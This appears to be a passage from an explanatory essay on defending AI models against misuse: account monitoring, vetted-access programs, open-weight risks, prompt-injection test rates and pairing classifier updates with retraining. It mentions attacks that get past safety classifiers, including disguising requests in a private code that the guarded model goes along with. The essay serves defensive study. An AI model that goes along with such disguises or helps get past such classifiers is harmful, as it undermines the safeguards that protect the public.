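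Monitoring a whole account can reveal what no single exchange does. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and each of that person's requests is only twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. If the requests were independent, the evidence would accumulate as follows:

| Requests of this kind | Approximate probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% |
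| 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 91% |

A classifier that evaluates only the latest request would have the same weak evidence each time. Lowering its threshold enough to block these requests would also block many ordinary ones.

Real requests aren't independent. A security student might send 20 suspicious-looking questions for one innocent reason, so the true probability that a user is malicious would rise more slowly with each request. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts or companies. Even so, account monitoring should handle this, by investigating or banning the user while leaving everyone else free to ask the same questions.

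Developers already do some of this. In September 2026, Anthropic's threat intelligence team reported on malicious operations it had identified and disrupted over eight months, according to *Security*, a page listing the company's announcements.

### When the same request can be legitimate

A classifier can't tell a penetration tester from a criminal who sends the same request, and retraining the guarded model doesn't solve this either. During the dispute over Fable 5, Willison quoted a critic who argued that the Amazon researchers' prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the ability to answer them would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. This is a strong objection to training the ability out of a model that programmers use to secure their own code. It is weaker against blocking the requests for most users, since users the developer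 has checked would still have access.

Access limits are the natural tool when updating the classifier is not enough. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a program that gives vetted security professionals its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Such a program lets a developer keep a strict classifier for the public while still helping vetted professionals. It also makes those professionals' accounts more valuable to thieves, so the developer still has to monitor what verified users do.

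### Models that anyone can download

Relying on classifier updates assumes that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer can publish a classifier alongside it, but a user who wants harmful answers can leave the classifier out.

An honest company might install an open-weight classifier and keep it up to date, but the developer can't make it do so and can't see new attacks on the company's system unless the company reports them. Updates to the classifier therefore work more like updates to other downloadable software, and some users will run old versions for years.

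Protection in the weights is more important for open-weight models. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, argues that a company hosting such a model will want it to have reasonable alignment by default. iAfrica reports that open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, with a rate of 94.3%, while Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant, at 2.3% within 15 attacks. These figures cover attacks on a company's AI agent, where the company wants the defense to work, and don't measure protection against a user who deliberately removes the safeguards.

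Safety training is a weaker barrier against someone who has the model's weights, because they can fine-tune them again. The developer also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Most of the protection has to come before release, from training the model, leaving certain dangerous material out of the training data, or deciding not to publish the weights.

Open-weight models also limit what a classifier on a closed model can achieve. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5's results when Anthropic investigated the bypass, is open-weight. An attacker who wanted only those results could have used Kimi K2.7 without any classifier. A classifier on Fable 5 is most valuable for abilities that no freely available model has, and there will be fewer of these as open-weight models improve.

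### From the classifier to the next model

A developer that hosts its own model can respond to an attack in two stages. It first updates the classifier to block the attack. It then pairs the confirmed examples and their variants with good responses and includes them when it next trains the model. The updated classifier protects users during the weeks or months in between.

Retraining the model is useful even if the classifier already blocks the attack, because the next variation may get past the classifier. Suppose 5% of new variations do. If the model refuses 59% of those, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, about 2.1% of the new variations will succeed. If it refuses 91.5%, as GPT-6 Astra did, about 0.4% will. These estimates assume that the model and the classifier fail independently. An attack that gets past one is probably more likely than average to get past the other,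 so the real benefit would be smaller.

Some attacks work only because the guarded model goes along with a disguise, such as writing in a private code. Training the model not to do so could stop these attacks. Cunningham and colleagues list this training as future work, along with using the classifier's signals to influence how the model chooses its words.

The public evidence that laboratories combine the two stages is incomplete:

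- Clymer and colleagues describe the practice most clearly. Their developer adds jailbreaks from its classifiers, a bounty program and the internet to the training data for both the model and the classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. But this developer is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't show that anyone can safely retrain a frontier model every day.
- Anthropic says that it uses classifiers alongside safety training and the analysis of past misuse. After the Amazon report, it described a new classifier and promised further classifier updates. It didn't say whether it would also use the attack to train a later model.
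- Google put attacks on Gemini 2.0 into the training of Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI trained its Atlas agent on newly discovered attacks. Both cases show attacks entering a model's training, but neither company described a classifier update that protected users in the meantime.

Some laboratories probably update the classifier first and retrain the model later, since both methods exist and combining them makes sense. But no developer appears to have published the full history of one attack, from the first classifier fix to a retrained model that resists the attack without the classifier. Such a history would show how long the model depended on the classifier to stop the attack, and whether the developer could later relax the classifier to block fewer harmless requests.

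Retraining the model also creates work if the system includes a probe, because even a small fine-tune can change the activations the probe reads. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments, but the final system reads the activations of Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards. A separate classifier reads text, so the developer can keep using it with the new model, though it still needs testing.

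The developer can refit a probe using the old labeled examples, but first has to run the retrained model on them to obtain new activations. For the 49-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, processing 75 million tokens would take about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is roughly 2.4 times the computation needed to fine-tune the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier on 300 million tokens, but still a small amount of computation. The developer then has to reset the thresholds and test the whole system again before release. A company that retrained its model every 24 hours, like Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer, would have to repeat these steps each time.
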